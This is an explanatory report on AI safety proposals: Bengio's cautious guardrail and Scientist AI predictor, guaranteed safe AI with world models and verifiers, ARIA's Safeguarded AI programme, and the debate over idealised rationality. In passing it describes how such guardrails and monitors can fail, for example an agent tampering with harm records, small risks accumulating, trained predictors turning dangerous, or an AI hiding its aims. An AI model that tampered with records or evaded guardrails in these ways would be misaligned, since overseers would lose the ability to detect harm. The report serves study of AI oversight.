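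Both results assume exact probabilities and a prior above zero for the true theory, but real systems have incomplete hypotheses and usually can't perform exact inference. The data may also fail to distinguish between two theories that matter. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs and the other when somebody records it, and their predictions agree until an agent tampers with the records. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list, so an agent can avoid the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

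Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown subset of the features earns a point each, with noise added. The machine explodes and ends the game if a reward is too large, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible subsets, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with α close to 1, the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory led to many deaths when it allowed risks of up to 10% per action, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The experiment supports the mathematics, but it gives little reason to prefer the new rule to an average in a small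 problem where the agent's list of theories is complete.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail of this kind needs something that produces honest probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. According to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio announced a nonprofit, LawZero, on 3 June 2025 to develop it. The design is meant to answer the objection that a coherent reasoner can hold any goal, by keeping the reasoning and leaving out the goal. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarised the idea as building honesty into AI and getting safety from that honesty.

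*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full design, which uses both of the foundations in this report. The predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the probabilities of a Bayesian whose prior over structural causal models favours those with short descriptions, and who updates on a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it reports these probabilities regardless of its answer's effects, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

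A network that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human aims, so the developers label most text as something a person said. For example, the data record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, which is true. The network must then estimate whether the claim itself is true, treating it as one possible explanation of why people wrote what they did. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts.

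The other main requirement concerns the kind of incentive the bank forecaster had. Developers may train the predictor to foresee the effects of its answers, but they must never reward it for those effects. In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 99% would both come true once published. The predictor reports what would follow from each, and ordinary code around it chooses between them by a rule people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

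The same code uses the predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, written do(release), with the probability if it withholds the answer. It needs the do operator for the same reason the hospital did. If the system mostly releases answers in safe situations, past releases will look harmless whatever their effect. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. It would allow an answer that raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.15%, which adds 0.4, but ten answers that each add 0.4 could raise the chance to about 5.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would have to control this accumulation separately.

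This comparison is at Pearl's interventional level, so a trial can in principle check it. For the same reason, a guardrail that monitors deaths would approve a treatment that kills 30% of severe patients and saves a different 40%.

Even with an honest objective, training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, one whose answers cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The main theorem groups predictors into bands by their distance from the ideal probabilities. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and training can multiply the share in a band by at most C, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. With R at one in a billion and C at 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof takes a few lines because an average over bands cannot exceed the highest value in any band.

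The safety argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if one predictor in 100 underrates slow psychological harm in general, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues present the small number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Still, much of the safety case rests on the assumption that errors rarely share a cause, which nobody has yet tested.

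A network's stated probabilities may also differ from what it represents internally, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. The design reduces this problem by making the network reason through explicit statements, each with its own probability, and by penalising reasoning that does not support the conclusion. LawZero describes this as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this check would miss knowledge the network cannot put into words.

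LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists what the argument does not cover: deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The last omission is serious because one of the system's main intended uses is as a guardrail for agents.

In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) quoted Bengio as very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of training data must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it, and their 2026 paper reports no trained predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. Critics doubt that the system can be ready in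 time to matter, because other developers' models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

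A program that controls the water level in a tank is a simple example. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute and the inlet takes 4 minutes to close. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 cm. If the program starts closing the inlet at 90 cm, the level can rise by at most another 8 cm, so it never exceeds 98 cm. This proof covers every pump behaviour the model allows, which no number of test runs could do.

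Now suppose that engineers fit a stronger pump that raises the level by 3 cm a minute. The level can reach 102 cm and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. If a verifier calculates that the chance of an overflow is below one in a million under that model, but the engineers are only 99% sure of the model, they can conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%.

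Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that it should err on the side of caution where possible. The engineers could assume a rise of up to 5 cm a minute and start closing the inlet at 75 cm. They could also install a monitor that compares the actual rise with the model and hands control to a simple backup program when the two disagree. Both remedies work well for a tank but less well for a system that talks to people, because nobody has equations for how a conversation affects a user, let alone a cautious limit on those effects.

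The specification raises a similar problem, since "the user comes to no harm" is harder to write down formally than "the level stays below 100 cm". Bengio and colleagues would state the rule in ordinary language and have the predictor assign probabilities to its possible meanings. A reading with a probability of 20% would still count against an action that is harmful under that reading. This moves much of the difficulty to the predictor, which has to understand the language well enough to assign those probabilities.

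The most common objection is that large neural networks cannot be specified at all. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has no natural parts for a proof to refer to, and theorems about extracting a world model from an agent's choices assume that we already know the agent's goals. Supporters answer that a verifier can check the network's output instead of the network itself. A safe plan or a correct program may be very hard to find but comparatively easy to check, so an untrusted AI can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

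The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and describes two large changes in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, because AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient.

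The new plan starts with cybersecurity, where verification has its best record. In an earlier American programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood them. The work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI agents can reduce it. The tools are fully funded, some money for applications is still available, and the programme ends in late 2027.

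These changes respond sensibly to the objections, but they also narrow the claim. Software has a definite meaning, so a world model of it can be nearly exact. A proof that a program has no security flaw of a certain kind helps protect hospitals and power grids from attack, including attack by AI systems, but it does not show what aims the AI that wrote the program has. According to Ammann, the programme's progress depends on how far AI agents will remain steerable, which is an open question. Ammann also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to check.

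### The dispute over idealised rationality

All of these proposals start from an ideal, whether a perfect Bayesian, an agent that maximises its utility or an exact model of the world. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned this starting point in a 2018 essay, "Realism about rationality". He described a mindset in which rationality resembles momentum, which physicists can describe with a simple and exact theory. He thought it might be more like evolutionary fitness, which is real and useful to biologists but depends on the details of an organism and its surroundings, so no short formula can identify which animals are fit. If intelligence is like fitness, theorems about ideal agents may be of little help in understanding the AI systems that people build.

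Ngo's 2020 essay "Against strong Bayesianism" applied the criticism to probability. It rejected the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal that should shape how we think about human and artificial minds, though it did not object to Bayesian statistics. An ideal reasoner starts with every hypothesis and unlimited computing power, so the theory leaves out the work that takes most of a real mind's effort, such as forming concepts and thinking of good hypotheses. Similarly, a book that lists the best move in every possible chess position is an ideal player, but studying it would teach us little about how a good player with limited memory thinks.

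Eliezer Yudkowsky defended idealised theory in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), an imaginary conversation in which people want to aim a rocket at the Moon before anybody understands orbits. The mathematicians study a cannonball fired around a perfectly round Earth with no air. Critics complain that real rockets do not work like that, and the mathematicians answer that anyone who cannot say how to aim in the simple case does not know how to aim in the complicated one. On this view, the theory removes confusion about what the designers of future machines want, rather than describing those machines.

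The analogy assumes what Ngo doubts. Newton's cannonball helps because physicists can calculate how air and an uneven Earth change its path and correct for them. No comparable method exists for minds in general, and Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example showed that following Bayes' rule exactly can make predictions worse when the hypotheses are wrong. Yet some idealised results have clarified real problems without any such correction. A developer who has seen the bank diagram knows to ask who will read the forecasts, even if the trained network only roughly maximises its score. A hospital can use the causal hierarchy theorem to work out which questions its records cannot answer, whatever program it buys. These results identify mistakes in a plan, and they apply to imperfect systems because they concern the objective or the data rather than the quality of the reasoner.

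Ngo's objection is stronger against a safety case that needs a real network to come close to the ideal. Scientist AI is the clearest example, since its argument compares trained networks with an exact Bayesian that nobody can build. Bengio and colleagues propose a test of part of this argument. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by distance from the target and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not establish it, because the search could have missed them.
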